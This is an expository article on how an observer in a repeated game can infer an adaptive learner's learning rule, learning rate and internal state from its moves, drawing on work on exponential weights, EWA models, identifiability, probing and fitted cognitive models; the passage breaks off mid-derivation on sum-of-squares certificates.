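# Inferring how an adaptive agent learns from the moves it makes

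## What a counterpart can infer from a learner's moves

When an agent adapts while playing a repeated game, its moves carry information about how it adapts. An observer can try to work backwards from those moves to the learning procedure that produced them. Econometricians face this problem when they estimate how bidders or firms respond to experience, engineers when they fit equations to a system they can watch only from outside, and psychologists when they model people's choices in the laboratory. The problem is more complicated in games because the observer is often the other player, who supplies part of the agent's experience, can choose moves that reveal more about the agent, and may hope to profit from what it finds out. Below, the *learner* is the agent that adapts and the *counterpart* is the player who observes it.

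A very small game shows most of the difficulties. In each round, the learner and its counterpart simultaneously choose Left or Right. The learner earns 1 point if it matches the counterpart and nothing otherwise, and it then sees what each of its actions would have earned. The cumulative payoff difference, m, is the points Left would have earned the learner so far minus the points Right would have earned. In this game, m equals the number of times the counterpart has played Left minus the number of times it has played Right, so the counterpart chooses whether m rises or falls by 1 each round.

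Suppose the learner uses exponential weights, a standard procedure for learning against an unpredictable opponent. It gives each action a weight that grows exponentially with that action's past payoffs, and it picks actions in proportion to their weights. With two actions, the probability of Left is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−ηm)).

Equivalently, the log-odds of Left, ln(p/(1−p)), equal ηm, where η is the learning rate. Each further point in favour of Left adds η to the log-odds. Hartline's (2026) review of the field, *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, divides payoffs by their maximum h and writes the weights as powers of 1 + ε, so η = ln(1 + ε)/h. For a game of n rounds with k actions, the textbook setting is ε = √(ln k / n). The learner's average shortfall against the best fixed action in hindsight is then at most 2h√(ln k / n). A learner whose average shortfall goes to zero as games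 get longer, as it does here, is called a *no-regret learner*. A counterpart who knows the length of the game and suspects textbook tuning can therefore guess the learning rate before the first move.

### Three targets and three kinds of record

The counterpart may try to infer any of three things. The *learning rule* is the function that turns the learner's past experience into its next choice, which may be random. Exponential weights is one such rule. The *learning rate* is the number in the rule that sets how strongly the learner responds to each new experience. The *internal state* is whatever the learner carries from round to round, which here is the running difference m and any initial bias towards one side.

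A counterpart can predict the learner's next move from the current log-odds alone, the product ηm, without knowing either factor. It needs η to predict how the learner will react when the counterpart changes its play, and it also needs the learning rule to predict the learner's behaviour in situations unlike any in the record.

In the matching game, the counterpart can work out the learner's state by counting its own moves. Counting is not enough when the learner sees only the payoff of the action it took, a setting called bandit learning. Exponential weights needs a payoff for every action, so in Hartline's version the learner uses estimates. For the action it took, the estimate is the payoff it received divided by the probability with which it chose that action. For every other action, the estimate is zero. The state now depends on which actions the learner happened to draw, and also on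 η, which affects the probabilities used in the estimates. The counterpart can therefore no longer reconstruct the state first and estimate η afterwards.

How much the counterpart can recover also depends on what it sees. In the most informative case, it sees the learner's mixed strategy, the probability p, rather than only the action drawn from it. A population can supply such a record. If thousands of drivers choose between two roads, the share on each road behaves like a mixed strategy. *Data-Scarce Identification of Game Dynamics via Sum-of-Squares Optimization* (Sakos, Varvitsiotis and Piliouras, 2023) uses this kind of traffic as its motivating example and assumes that the observer knows the players' payoffs. If the counterpart sees p and knows that the learner uses exponential weights, it can calculate the learning rate η from a single round of the matching game, without statistical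 estimation. A learner that moves from 50% to 52.5% after one Left now has log-odds of 0.1, so η is 0.1.

More often the counterpart sees only actions. A single Left is compatible with any p above zero. The counterpart has to estimate probabilities from frequencies, but the learner keeps changing those probabilities as it learns.

A counterpart can infer least when it sees only the learner's actions and does not know the learner's payoffs. In an online advertising auction, for example, an analyst may see every bid and know the rules without knowing what a click is worth to a given bidder. Hartline reviews a method by Nekipelov and colleagues that assumes only that the bidder has low regret. For each alternative bid z, the analyst calculates how bidding z throughout would have changed the bidder's clicks and payments. Assuming that the bidder's regret is at most r then gives a linear inequality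 relating r to the bidder's value per click, v. Together, the inequalities define a convex set of pairs (v, r) that could explain the bids, with a wider range of possible values when regret is larger. The method requires no assumption about which algorithm the bidder uses, and for the same reason it cannot identify the learning rule or the learning rate.

### Measuring what a record can settle

A rule, rate or state is *identifiable* if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), a study of how to infer what people want from the comparisons they make, defines identifiability as recovery from infinite, exhaustive samples. Two learners are *observationally equivalent* if every possible record of play has the same probability with either one, whatever the counterpart does. The counterpart then cannot tell them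 apart, however long it watches and whichever moves it chooses.

Two learners that are not equivalent can still be impossible to tell apart from one continuous run. Two learning rates, for example, can give records different probabilities even though an endless record would not show which one produced it. *Parameter estimation in softmax decision-making models with linear objective functions* (Reverdy and Leonard, 2015), which studies how to fit logistic choice rules of the kind above, roughly defines parameters as identified when different values give the data different likelihoods. This definition is sensible for repeated independent samples, but it does not guarantee that one continuous run with an adaptive agent will reveal the parameter values.

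*Sample complexity* is the number of interactions needed to reach a stated accuracy with a stated probability. For the learning rate, it is the smallest number of interactions, n, for which the estimate is within a distance *a* of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ.

The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is the average evidence per observation that separates a true distribution P from a rival Q:

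D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

One move by the learner contributes, on average, p ln(p/q) + (1−p) ln((1−p)/(1−q)) of evidence, where p is the probability of Left under the truth and q is its probability under the rival. Evidence adds up over rounds, and a counterpart that wants odds of 20 to 1 needs a total of about ln 20, or 3. Suppose the learner's rate is 0.1 and the rival hypothesis is 0.2. (This and every other number for the matching game is an original calculation, not a published result.) If m stayed at 10, the two rates would predict Left with probabilities of 73% and 88%. Each round would then contribute about 0.083 on average, so the counterpart would need about 36 rounds. If m stayed at 100, both rates would predict Left almost always, and the counterpart would need more than 7,000 rounds. If m stayed at 0, both rates would predict Left with probability 50%, so no number of rounds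 could distinguish them.

*Fisher information* does the same job for estimating a number instead of choosing between two. It is the average squared sensitivity of the log-probability of the data to the parameter:

I(η) = E[(∂ ln P(action; η)/∂η)²].

The divergence between two nearby learning rates, η and η + Δ, is about ½I(η)Δ², where I(η) is the Fisher information. The standard error of any unbiased estimate of the rate is at least the inverse square root of the total information, which is the Cramér–Rao bound. Reverdy and Leonard give conditions under which the maximum-likelihood estimate, the parameter value that makes the observed choices most probable, approaches this bound as the number of observed choices grows.

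### Learners that no record can tell apart

Follow-the-perturbed-leader adds a random number to each action's cumulative payoff and picks the action with the higher total. If the learner draws these numbers afresh every round from a Gumbel distribution, it chooses each action with the same probability as it would under exponential weights, although the two procedures look different.

The proof for two actions is short, and *Move from Perturbed scheme to exponential weighting average* (2015) gives its core. The difference between two Gumbel draws of scale β follows a logistic distribution. Left wins whenever the noise for Right minus the noise for Left is less than m, which happens with probability 1/(1 + e^(−m/β)). This is the exponential-weights formula with η = 1/β. *Efficient Learning in Polyhedral Games via Best Response Oracles* (2023) uses the same correspondence to set the noise scale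 for its experiments. In *Online Linear Optimization via Smoothing* (2014), Abernethy, Lee and colleagues trace the result to a personal communication from Adam Kalai and suspect that it was already folklore among researchers on models of random choice.

They also prove a more general result for one-dimensional decisions, which include the choice between two actions. It covers learners that maximise past payoff minus a penalty on extreme mixtures, such as exponential weights. Each such penalty matches a noise distribution that reproduces the learner's choices exactly, and each continuous noise distribution with a finite mean matches a penalty. This one-to-one match does not hold in general when there are more than two actions. For a two-action learner that responds only to m, then, a counterpart can recover only the curve that maps m to p. It cannot tell from any record of moves whether the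 agent computed a probability and tossed a weighted coin, or added random noise to its totals and took the larger.

Drawing fresh noise each round is essential. A learner that keeps one Gumbel draw for the whole game has the same chance of playing Left in any single round as a learner that uses exponential weights, but it switches sides at the same value of m every time. A counterpart that moves m back and forth across that value will notice. Hartline's formal definition of follow-the-perturbed-leader has the learner draw its noise once, before play begins, but he prefers new noise every round for games, where the opponent can react.

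The other equivalence is between the learning rate and the value of a point. If the learner values each point at c, which is unknown to the counterpart, its log-odds are ηcm, and the counterpart can infer only the product ηc from its moves. A learner with η = 0.1 that values a point at 1 behaves the same as one with η = 0.05 that values a point at 2. In *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models*, van Maanen and Miletić (2020) make this point about the reinforcement-learning models that psychologists fit to human choices, where β is the sensitivity of choice to value and γ is the subjective worth of a point. Researchers usually fix γ at 1 without comment, so a personality trait that correlates with the fitted β may really correlate with how much people care about the points. The paper describes the quantity that can be inferred as the ratio β/γ, but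 its learning equation implies the product. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) contains a similar proof for people who label which of two outcomes is better. In that case even the sign is ambiguous, because reliable judges with one set of preferences produce the same labels as contrary judges with the reverse preferences. For a learner, assuming that the learning rate is positive settles the sign. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025) show in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* that in larger games the ambiguity covers whole families of payoff matrices.

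How much this limits the counterpart depends on the learning rule. The learners that van Maanen and Miletić discuss keep a running average, V ← V + α(γr − V), where r is the latest reward. Here α sets both how strongly a new reward registers and how quickly old ones fade, since a reward from j updates ago carries (1−α)^j times the weight of the latest. A change in the payoff scale multiplies all those weights equally and doesn't affect how quickly they fade, so α stays identifiable even when β and γ do not. Exponential weights counts all past rewards equally, so the counterpart has no fading to measure and can infer the learning rate only as part of the product. This doesn't matter for predicting the next move in the same game, but it does matter to a counterpart that wants to know whether the learner moves fast because it learns fast or because it has a lot at stake.

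### How much an endless run reveals

Suppose the counterpart knows the payoffs and the learner's rule, sees only the learner's actions, and wants to infer η. It always plays Left, so m grows by 1 each round and the learner gradually shifts towards Left. The following calculation is original and assumes that the learner starts with no preference between the actions and adds no noise of its own.

The information about η in one round is m²p(1−p). The factor m² is there because a small change in η moves the log-odds m times as far. The factor p(1−p) is the variance of the learner's choice, and it vanishes as the learner becomes sure of itself. For η = 0.1:

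| Payoff difference m | Chance of the worse action | Information about η in that round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 10 | 27% | 19.7 |
| 24 | 8.3% | 43.9 |
| 50 | 0.67% | 16.6 |
| 100 | 0.0045% | 0.45 |
| 200 | 0.0000002% | 0.00008 |

Information peaks when the learner picks the better action about 92% of the time, and after that it collapses, because the exponential fall in p(1−p) overwhelms the growth of m². To get the total, substitute x = ηm and replace the sum by an integral:

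Σ m²p(1−p) ≈ (1/η³) ∫₀^∞ x²eˣ/(1+eˣ)² dx = (π²/6)/η³ ≈ 1.645/η³.

The total information about η is finite. At η = 0.1 it is about 1,645. The first 50 rounds provide about 85% of it, and the first 100 provide nearly all of it. However long the counterpart watches, the standard error of its estimate cannot fall below 1/√1,645, or about 0.025, which is a quarter of η.

On average, the learner chooses the worse action only about seven times in an infinite run. The counterpart has to estimate the learning rate from when those mistakes happen. After the last one, the learner plays Left forever, as it would with any other positive learning rate.

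Even 0.025 is probably too optimistic. Reverdy and Leonard simulated a chooser with ten options and a true sensitivity of 4, running 100 simulations for each record length. With fewer than 50 observations, the average estimate was too high. The spread of the estimates closely matched the theoretical distribution only beyond about 100 observations, and by then the learner's moves in the matching game are no longer informative.

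Even an infinitely long record of a single run does not determine the learning rate η, although different learning rates produce different probability distributions over the learner's moves. If the counterpart could restart the learner from scratch, about 24 fresh runs would reduce the standard error to 5% of η.

A counterpart can estimate a slow learner's learning rate, η, with a smaller relative error than a fast learner's. The minimum relative error is about 0.78√η, which is 25% at η = 0.1 and 8% at η = 0.01. It is smaller at η = 0.01 because the slower learner makes about seventy mistakes before it settles, which gives the counterpart more evidence. With the textbook setting of η for two actions, the minimum is about 22% for a learner tuned for 100 rounds and about 7% for one tuned for 10,000. Longer games help the counterpart here only because learners tuned for them are slower.

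### Probing and persistent excitation

The counterpart can learn more about η by changing its own play. Once the learner has settled on Left, the counterpart switches to Right and stays there until the learner has settled on the other move. During this sweep, m passes through the informative range on both sides of zero, so a full sweep provides information of about 3,290, twice as much as an endless run of steady play. A standard error of 5% of η, or 0.005, requires information of 40,000, or about 12 sweeps. If each sweep takes m from 100 to −100 or back, the counterpart needs some 2,400 rounds to reach this precision, which steady play would never reach. Choosing moves to make the learner reveal how it responds is called *probing*.

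Full sweeps waste rounds at the ends, where the learner is almost certain. Turning round at 50 and −50 instead reduces the number of rounds needed to roughly 1,400. To infer only the learning rate, the counterpart could raise m to 24 and then alternate Right and Left to keep it there, which takes a little over 900 rounds. Alternating from the first round would take around 320,000, because it would hold m at 0 or 1, where the learner chooses each move with a probability close to one half whatever its learning rate.

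Holding m at 24 has two weaknesses. First, the best value of m is about 2.4/η, so the counterpart needs a rough idea of η before it can choose m well. Second, and more seriously, the learner may have started with a lean b towards Left, which would make its log-odds ηm + b. If m barely changes, the counterpart learns this sum but very little about η and b separately, so a fast learner with no lean looks nearly the same as a slow learner with a strong one. Sweeping m over a range of values separates them, because b shifts the value of m at which the learner is undecided and η sets how sharply its preference changes around that value.

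In Reverdy and Leonard's general condition for logistic choice, the matrix of average squares and cross-products of the inputs must be positive definite, which means that any change in the unknown parameters would alter the probability of at least some choices. If the unknown parameters are a rate and a lean, the condition fails exactly when m never varies. System identification, the branch of engineering that fits equations to the observed behaviour of dynamic systems, has a corresponding requirement called *persistent excitation*. The inputs must keep varying in enough ways to distinguish all the unknown parameters for as long as the estimation lasts. Formally, if φ is the vector of inputs that multiply the unknown parameters, the sum of φφᵀ over every window of some fixed length must stay above a positive multiple of the identity matrix.

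For a learner, each term in the sum must be weighted by p(1−p), because the counterpart learns almost nothing from an input that makes the learner certain, however large that input is. To probe well, the counterpart therefore has to keep the learner uncertain. In the endless run of Left, m² grows without limit, so the unweighted sum indicates excellent excitation even though each new move gives the counterpart less and less information.

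All these counts assume that the learner uses exponential weights. A counterpart that does not know the rule has to estimate the curve from m to p point by point. If it knows the rule, 12 sweeps are enough to estimate the probability of Left at m = 15 to within about 1.1 percentage points. With no assumption about the curve's shape, the same accuracy takes about 1,200 sweeps, because each sweep visits m = 15 only once. Assuming that the curve is smooth would reduce that number considerably, but the estimate would then depend partly on the assumption rather than on the data alone.

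## Recovering known learning rules from recorded choices

To infer how a learner learns, an analyst usually fits several candidate rules to its recorded moves and keeps the one that predicts them best. Checking whether this finds the true rule is much easier with simulated learners than with people, because the analyst knows which rule each simulated learner uses. In *parameter recovery*, the analyst simulates a learner with known parameter values, fits the same rule to its moves and compares the estimates with the true values. In *model recovery*, the analyst simulates learners with different rules, fits every candidate to each record and counts how often the true rule predicts the moves best.

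Salmon (2001), in *An Evaluation of Econometric Models of Adaptive Learning*, used data simulated with known learning rules to test four econometric approaches. Economists had intended these approaches to identify the rules that subjects use in normal-form games, where players choose simultaneously and a table gives the payoffs for each combination of choices. All four had difficulty identifying which rule had generated the data. In a follow-up, *Evidence for Learning to Learn Behavior in Normal Form Games*, Salmon describes the problem as the usual tests' low power to reject incorrect models. A rule's good fit to a laboratory record is therefore weak evidence that the subjects used it, because it might well have fitted even if they had used another.

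### A model that contains its rivals

The economists Colin Camerer and Teck-Hua Ho built a model, experience-weighted attraction (EWA), that includes several of the competing rules as special cases. It is a convenient place to see why they are hard to separate. Ichimura and Bracht (2001), in *Estimation of Learning Models on Experimental Game Data*, set it out with three equations. The learner keeps an attraction A for each action s and a running measure N of how much experience it has:

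N(t) = ρN(t−1) + 1

Aₛ(t) = [φN(t−1)Aₛ(t−1) + wₛ(t)πₛ(t)] / N(t)

Pₛ(t+1) = exp(λAₛ(t)) / Σₖ exp(λAₖ(t))

Here πₛ(t) is the payoff that action s earned, or would have earned, against the opponent's actual move in round t. The weight wₛ(t) is 1 for the chosen action and δ for every other action, so δ measures how much weight the learner gives to payoffs it missed. The parameter φ sets how much of an attraction carries over to the next round, ρ does the same for the measure of experience, and λ sets how sensitive choices are to attractions.

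| Rule | δ | ρ | N(0) | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 0 | 1 | free |
| Belief learning | 1 | equal to φ | free | free |
| Exponential weights | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the reinforcement settings, N stays at 1 and an attraction is the faded sum of the payoffs the action earned. With the belief settings, an attraction is a weighted average of what the action would have earned against each of the opponent's past moves. If the initial attractions match the learner's initial beliefs, this average equals the action's expected payoff when the opponent's next move follows the faded frequencies of its earlier ones. A learner that seems to form a theory of its opponent therefore updates its attractions in almost the same way as one that only remembers its own rewards. The last row follows directly from the equations and is the learner from the matching game, with λ as its learning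 rate.

In that game, with ρ = 0 and N(0) = 1, the learner adds λ to the log-odds of the side it just played when it matches the counterpart, and adds λδ to the log-odds of the other side when it misses. Distinguishing reinforcement from belief learning therefore means determining whether the learner reacts to a miss at all and, if so, whether it reacts as strongly as it does to a match.

Ichimura and Bracht explain why this often cannot be determined from the data. They study matching pennies, a game in which one player wants to match and the other to mismatch. In equilibrium, both players choose each move with equal probability. A learner with λ = 0 does the same, whatever the values of its other parameters. As λ approaches zero, δ becomes the ratio of two tiny steps. When they plotted the likelihood, they found a ridge along which λδ was constant, so quite different values of δ fitted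 about equally well. Camerer and Ho had concluded from matching-pennies data that the two kinds of learning could not be told apart. Ichimura and Bracht agree, but add that this may be because people play the game close to equilibrium.

Suppose a belief-type learner (δ = 1, ρ = 0) with φ = 0.8 and λ = 0.2 plays the matching game against a counterpart that tosses a fair coin every round. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 against the best-fitting reinforcement rule then takes roughly 500 rounds, or about 1,900 if λ = 0.1. In the matching-pennies experiment on which Ichimura and Bracht modelled their simulations, ten pairs played 40 rounds each, making 800 choices in total.

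Estimating parameters is easier when the learning rule is known. Ichimura and Bracht simulated pairs of reinforcement learners 100 times for each set of true values and fitted the reinforcement model by maximum likelihood. With λ and φ both truly 0.2, estimates of λ from a single pair had a standard deviation of 0.096 after 50 rounds and 0.026 after 500. For φ, the standard deviation was 0.43 after 50 rounds, too large for the estimate to be useful, and 0.12 after 500. Estimating φ was much easier for learners with longer memories. With a true φ of 0.8, the standard deviation was 0.08 after 50 rounds and 0.02 after 500. The estimator assumed δ = 0, which settled Salmon's question in advance, so the ridge never arose and the results look far better than Salmon's.

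The initial preference was the only parameter that Ichimura and Bracht could not recover from a single pair. Its true value was 0, but in one set of simulations the estimates averaged −74 after 50 rounds and still had a standard deviation of 76 after 500. The effect of the starting preference shrinks by a factor of φ every round, so later rounds add almost no information about it. They recommend experiments with more players and fewer rounds. A counterpart facing one learner can follow that advice only if it can restart the learner, but it also has little use for a starting preference whose effect has already faded.

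### Different parameters, similar bids

James and Reagle (2013), in *Recoverability of Parameters from Learning Models*, simulated EWA agents in two bidding tasks and found that having more actions often did not make the effects of the parameters clearer. One task was a sealed-bid auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. The other was the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure, in which a person states a price and a random draw determines whether the trade happens and on what terms. They gave every agent the same random draws and compared the agents' probability distributions over bids after 50 rounds. In their version of EWA, the parameter κ sets whether attractions average past payoffs (κ = 0) or accumulate them (κ = 1). Their reference agent had δ = φ = κ = 1.

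In the auction, an agent with δ = 0, φ = 0.4 and κ = 0 was statistically indistinguishable from the reference agent, although it ignored every forgone payoff and forgot most of its experience each round. In the pricing task, reinforcement learning with perfect memory (δ = 0, φ = 1) was also indistinguishable from the reference agent at every tested value of κ except 0. When κ was 1, no combination of δ and φ made a detectable difference.

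"Indistinguishable" has a narrower meaning here than observational equivalence. James and Reagle used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The smallest gap they count as significant is about 0.096, the test's usual threshold for about 200 independent bids. A counterpart who saw thousands of bids from each distribution, held fixed, could detect many of the smaller gaps, but a learner's distribution changes before it has made that many bids.

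They also did the reverse comparison, keeping the parameters fixed and redrawing the random events 999 times. In the pricing task, agents with identical parameters usually ended up with significantly different distributions. James and Reagle see this as another obstacle to estimation, but it matters less if the analyst can see the draws. Maximum likelihood estimation uses the probability of each move given what the learner had experienced, so different histories can lead the same learner to behave differently without causing a problem, unless part of that experience is hidden.

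### Learning rate against randomness

Psychologists more often use the running-average learner, V ← V + α(r − V), whose choices depend on the values with sensitivity β. A lower β makes the choices more random. If the learner in the matching game updates both actions and starts with equal values, one Left by the counterpart raises the learner's log-odds of choosing Left by αβ. The increase is 0.4 both for a learner with α = 0.1 and β = 4 and for one with α = 0.2 and β = 2, so this reaction alone can't distinguish slow learning with decisive choice from fast learning with noisy choice.

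The two learners behave differently only as the experience fades or accumulates. Five rounds later, that single move still adds 0.24 to the slow learner's log-odds of playing Left and 0.13 to the fast one's, a difference of less than three percentage points in probability. After five Lefts in a row, the slow learner plays Left 84% of the time and the fast one 79%. After a very long run of Lefts, these rise to 98% and 88%, because each learner's log-odds approach its β.

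If the counterpart tosses a coin each round and the true values are α = 0.2 for the learning rate and β = 2 for the sensitivity, 200 rounds give standard errors of about 0.08 for α and 0.65 for β. The errors have a correlation of about −0.7, so an analyst who overestimates the learning rate will typically underestimate the sensitivity. This is a serious problem when comparing individuals, because a person whose choices became noisier without any change in learning could easily appear to learn at a different speed.

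Estimating α and β is much easier when the schedule of moves combines long runs of one move with sudden switches. The long runs show how decisive the learner becomes when it has no reason for doubt, which reveals β. The speed at which the learner follows a switch reveals α. Reversal-learning experiments, in which the better option stays the same for a while and then changes without warning, have this structure.

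### What the learner counts as a success

All these fits need the learner's payoffs as an input, and experimenters normally use the money they paid. Xie (2019), in *Monetary Payoff and Utility Function in Adaptive Learning Models*, a Bank of Canada working paper, shows that this is risky because adding the same constant c to every payoff can change how an EWA learner behaves, although it changes nothing in ordinary choice theory. If δ = 1, the learner credits c to every action, so the constant cancels. If δ is below 1, the learner credits c to the action it chose and only δc to the others. With ρ = 0 and N(0) = 1, the constant then adds λ(1−δ)c to the log-odds of an action each time it is chosen, however badly it turned out. A positive constant therefore makes the learner more likely to repeat its choices, and a negative one makes it more likely to switch.

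Xie proves that the constant drops out exactly when the learner gives chosen and unchosen actions the same weight on new payoffs and lets their old attractions fade equally. Otherwise, the constant determines which outcome counts as neither a success nor a failure. An analyst who uses dollar amounts assumes that this outcome is zero dollars, but a player who can reasonably hope for $9 may well regard $1 as a failure.

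To measure how much error the assumption causes, Xie simulated 500 pairs of players for 50 rounds of a coordination game and repeated the simulation 100 times. A safe choice paid $4. A risky one paid $9 if both players took it and $1 otherwise. The simulated players valued money at its square root and weighted forgone payoffs differently depending on whether they were worse or better than the payoff they received.

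| Utility assumed in the fit | Weight on worse forgone payoffs (true value 0.5) | Weight on better forgone payoffs (true value 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| True utility | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Dollar amounts | 1.76 | 0.52 |
| True utility plus a constant of 2 | 0.79 | 0.94 |
| Estimated together with the learning rule | 0.51 | 0.79 |

Fitting the model with dollar amounts reverses the order of the two weights, so the analyst would conclude that players give the most weight to the options they were right to avoid. The errors are mainly in the weights that separate reinforcement from belief learning, while the estimates of how quickly attractions fade were off by less than 10%. In real data from two earlier laboratory studies, Xie rejects the hypothesis that utility equals money and finds that subjects treated a reward of zero as a failure.

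The counterpart can use the same result to test which kind of learner it faces. If it can give the learner a bonus of 5 points every round, whatever either player chooses, the belief-type learner above (φ = 0.8, λ = 0.2) will play as before. A reinforcement learner with the same φ and λ will soon choose the same side more than 99% of the time, provided that it counts the bonus as part of its payoff. The counterpart could tell the two apart in about 20 rounds, compared with about 500 if it watched them play against a coin.

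### Larger samples and moving targets

Salmon assumed a sample of 40 subjects, which Xie says was common at the time. More recent experiments have used around 1,000, and Xie's simulations show that 1,000 subjects and 50 rounds are enough to recover the learning parameters and the utility function together. On this view, economists had trouble estimating learning models because they had collected too little data.

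That reply is a good one for laboratory economics, but it applies only partly to a counterpart in a game. Xie's 50,000 choices come from simulated players who all share one rule and one utility function. Real people differ, and Xie cites work by Wilcox showing that unmodelled differences between people bias such comparisons in favour of reinforcement learning. Fitting each person separately removes the bias, but each fit then has only a short record to use. A counterpart with a single opponent has this problem from the start, unless it has met many similar learners before.

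A player may also have no fixed rule to recover. In a follow-up experiment, Salmon collected additional kinds of data to get round the weakness of the usual tests. The results favoured what he calls learning to learn, in which subjects change their decision rule over time. A longer record of such a player's choices is not necessarily better, because the early part reflects a rule the player has since abandoned.

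### Letting the data supply the rule

Every approach so far selects from a set of candidate rules that a researcher wrote. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) instead fitted a flexible function, a recurrent neural network. The network combines the last action and its outcome with its own previous state to form a new state, then turns that state into probabilities for the next action. A learning rule has the same structure, and each unit in the network holds one number of internal state. Ji-An and colleagues kept the networks very small, often between one and four units, so that they could examine what the fitted networks were computing.

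The animal data came from monkeys, rats and mice in three reward-learning tasks. Two monkeys supplied 15,500 trials, four rats about 34,000, and ten mice about 134,000 in one of the tasks. The networks predicted held-out choices better than any of the more than 30 classical models tested. Two units were enough for the simpler tasks and four for the hardest. The human data came from three other tasks with between 918 and 1,961 participants, each of whom made only 150 to 200 choices. The best networks for these tasks had 5 to 20 units, though networks of two to four units still beat every classical model with the same number of state variables. Ji-An and colleagues acknowledge that some improvements were numerically modest.

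This flexibility requires more data. A network with one or two units has 40 to 80 adjustable parameters, while a classical model has 2 to 10. When trained on a single subject, the networks needed 500 to 3,000 trials to overtake the classical models. Ji-An and colleagues reduced this requirement by training one large network on all the subjects, then training a small network for each subject to match the large network's choice probabilities for that subject. In the hardest animal task, this reduced the trials needed per subject from 3,000 to 350. A counterpart could reduce its data needs this much only if it had records from many learners of the same kind.

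They also tested recovery themselves by fitting the networks to choices simulated from reinforcement learners and from Bayesian learners, which update a belief about which option is currently better. The best network predicted the choices as well as the rule that had generated them and used the same number of state variables. The fitted networks can also show which kind of learner they resemble. In the reversal task, a Bayesian learner treats a missing reward for one action as though the other had been rewarded, while a reinforcement learner drifts towards indifference. The network fitted to one monkey's choices also drifted towards indifference, but its learning rate varied with the strength of its current preference, which was not true of any classical model in the comparison.

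Other researchers have searched for rules in the form of short computer programs. Castro, Tomasev and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Symbolic Cognitive Models from Human and Animal Behavior*, used a large language model to propose changes to candidate programs and an evolutionary algorithm to keep the ones that predicted behaviour best. For each of three species performing a reward-learning task, the resulting programs beat the best existing cognitive model. According to a successor project, *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* (Kasenberg, Castro and colleagues, 2026), these programs did not match neural networks. The successor project's own models did match them overall.

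Kasenberg and colleagues used five datasets from humans, rats, flies and monkeys. They measured fit by normalised likelihood, which is roughly the average probability a model gave to the subject's actual choices. Their best programs improved on the handmade models by 5.8 percentage points for humans, 1.4 for rats in a two-step task, and about 0.5 in each of the other three datasets. Half a point is a small gain per choice. If the handmade model gives the observed choices a probability of 60%, it takes about 360 choices for a half-point improvement to produce odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the new program.

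The best-fitting programs were also nearly unreadable. They scored almost 13 times as high as the handmade models on a standard estimate of the effort a programmer needs to understand code. Kasenberg and colleagues therefore ran a second search for simpler programs that kept most of the fit. The simplest scored about 40% lower than the handmade models on the same estimate, and 54 of the 58 programs they evaluated still predicted choices significantly better than those models did.

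### Better prediction and the true rule

The rule that best predicts a learner's choices may not be the rule the learner uses. In simulations by Ji-An and colleagues, networks of gated units predicted the choices of simulated reinforcement learners as well as the true rule did, even though the networks work differently from the few lines of arithmetic that had produced those choices. Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026), in *Toward an automated science of the mind*, expect this problem to get worse as searches for rules become automatic, because a search can find different programs that no behavioural data can distinguish.

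Part of this doesn't matter to a counterpart, because two programs that always give the same choice probabilities after the same experience are the same learning rule. The main difficulty is that good prediction on a record shows agreement only on experiences like those in the record. Researchers normally test on held-out trials or subjects, but these come from the same experiment, with the same pattern of rewards. The two running-average learners above would score almost the same on a record with no long runs, but would differ by ten percentage points once the counterpart had played Left for long enough. A counterpart that uses a fitted model to build an adversary will tend to give the learner experiences unlike those in the record.

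More convincing evidence comes from a prediction that the rival rules would not make. In the human data, Kasenberg and colleagues found programs that seemed to update the value of the chosen option gradually, as most textbook models do. When they removed parts of the programs, they found that they could replace the gradual update with overwriting, so that only the latest reward counted. The values of the unchosen options, meanwhile, drifted towards the recent average reward. Together, these rules imply that a high reward on the last trial should make a person repeat the choice, but high rewards on earlier trials should make them switch. Standard models imply that earlier rewards also encourage repetition. Kasenberg and colleagues then tested for the predicted pattern with a regression and found it in the data.

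This is strong evidence against the standard gradual update for those players, but much weaker evidence for the particular program, since other rules could produce the same reversal. Jagadish and colleagues suggest using brain recordings to choose between programs that predict the same choices. Another player in a game can observe only the learner's moves, so its best option is to find experiences after which the remaining candidate programs predict different moves, and try to give the learner those experiences.

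## Recovering the equations of learning from five observations

Most of the fits described so far used hundreds or thousands of choices, and many still could not identify the learning rule. Sakos and colleagues recover the rule in several simulated games from only five observations. But each observation gives every player's mixed strategy and how fast that strategy is changing, which is much more information than a single choice. Their method, side-information assisted regression (SIAR), also excludes most candidate rules before using any data.

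### From a short run to an equation

SIAR describes learning as continuous motion. If x lists the mixed strategies of all the players, the equation ẋ = f(x) gives the velocity of each probability in the list. The function f is a *vector field*, which assigns a velocity to every possible combination of strategies. Exponential weights with a small learning rate approximately follows *replicator dynamics*, which is an equation of this kind. In these dynamics, an action's probability grows in proportion to its current size and to the gap between the action's payoff and the player's average payoff.

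The main example is matching pennies, with 1 point for the winner and −1 for the loser. Let x be the probability that the matching player chooses Heads and y the probability that the mismatching player does. Replicator dynamics then gives

ẋ = 2x(1−x)(2y−1)

ẏ = 2y(1−y)(1−2x)

An analyst who does not know these equations records the strategies and velocities at a few moments during one short run. The analyst picks a polynomial degree, such as 3, and looks for the polynomials of that degree that fit the recorded velocities with the least squared error. Many polynomials may fit equally well, so SIAR allows only those that satisfy certain constraints, which are the "side information" in its name.

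In matching pennies, Sakos and colleagues impose two constraints. *Forward invariance* requires every probability to stay between 0 and 1. *Positive correlation* requires that a player never moves in a direction that lowers its expected payoff, given what the others are currently doing. They took the general approach from *Learning Dynamical Systems with Side Information* (Ahmadi and El Khadir, 2020), which used other constraints to make up for scarce data in physics, cell biology and epidemiology.

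The constraints have to hold at every point of the strategy space, and a computer cannot check infinitely many points one by one. Sum-of-squares optimization gets round this by looking for an algebraic certificate. For the matching player, positive correlation says that ẋ(2y−1) is never negative. Under replicator dynamics, this product can be rewritten as

2x[(1−x)(2y−1)]² + 2(1−x)[x(2y−1)]².

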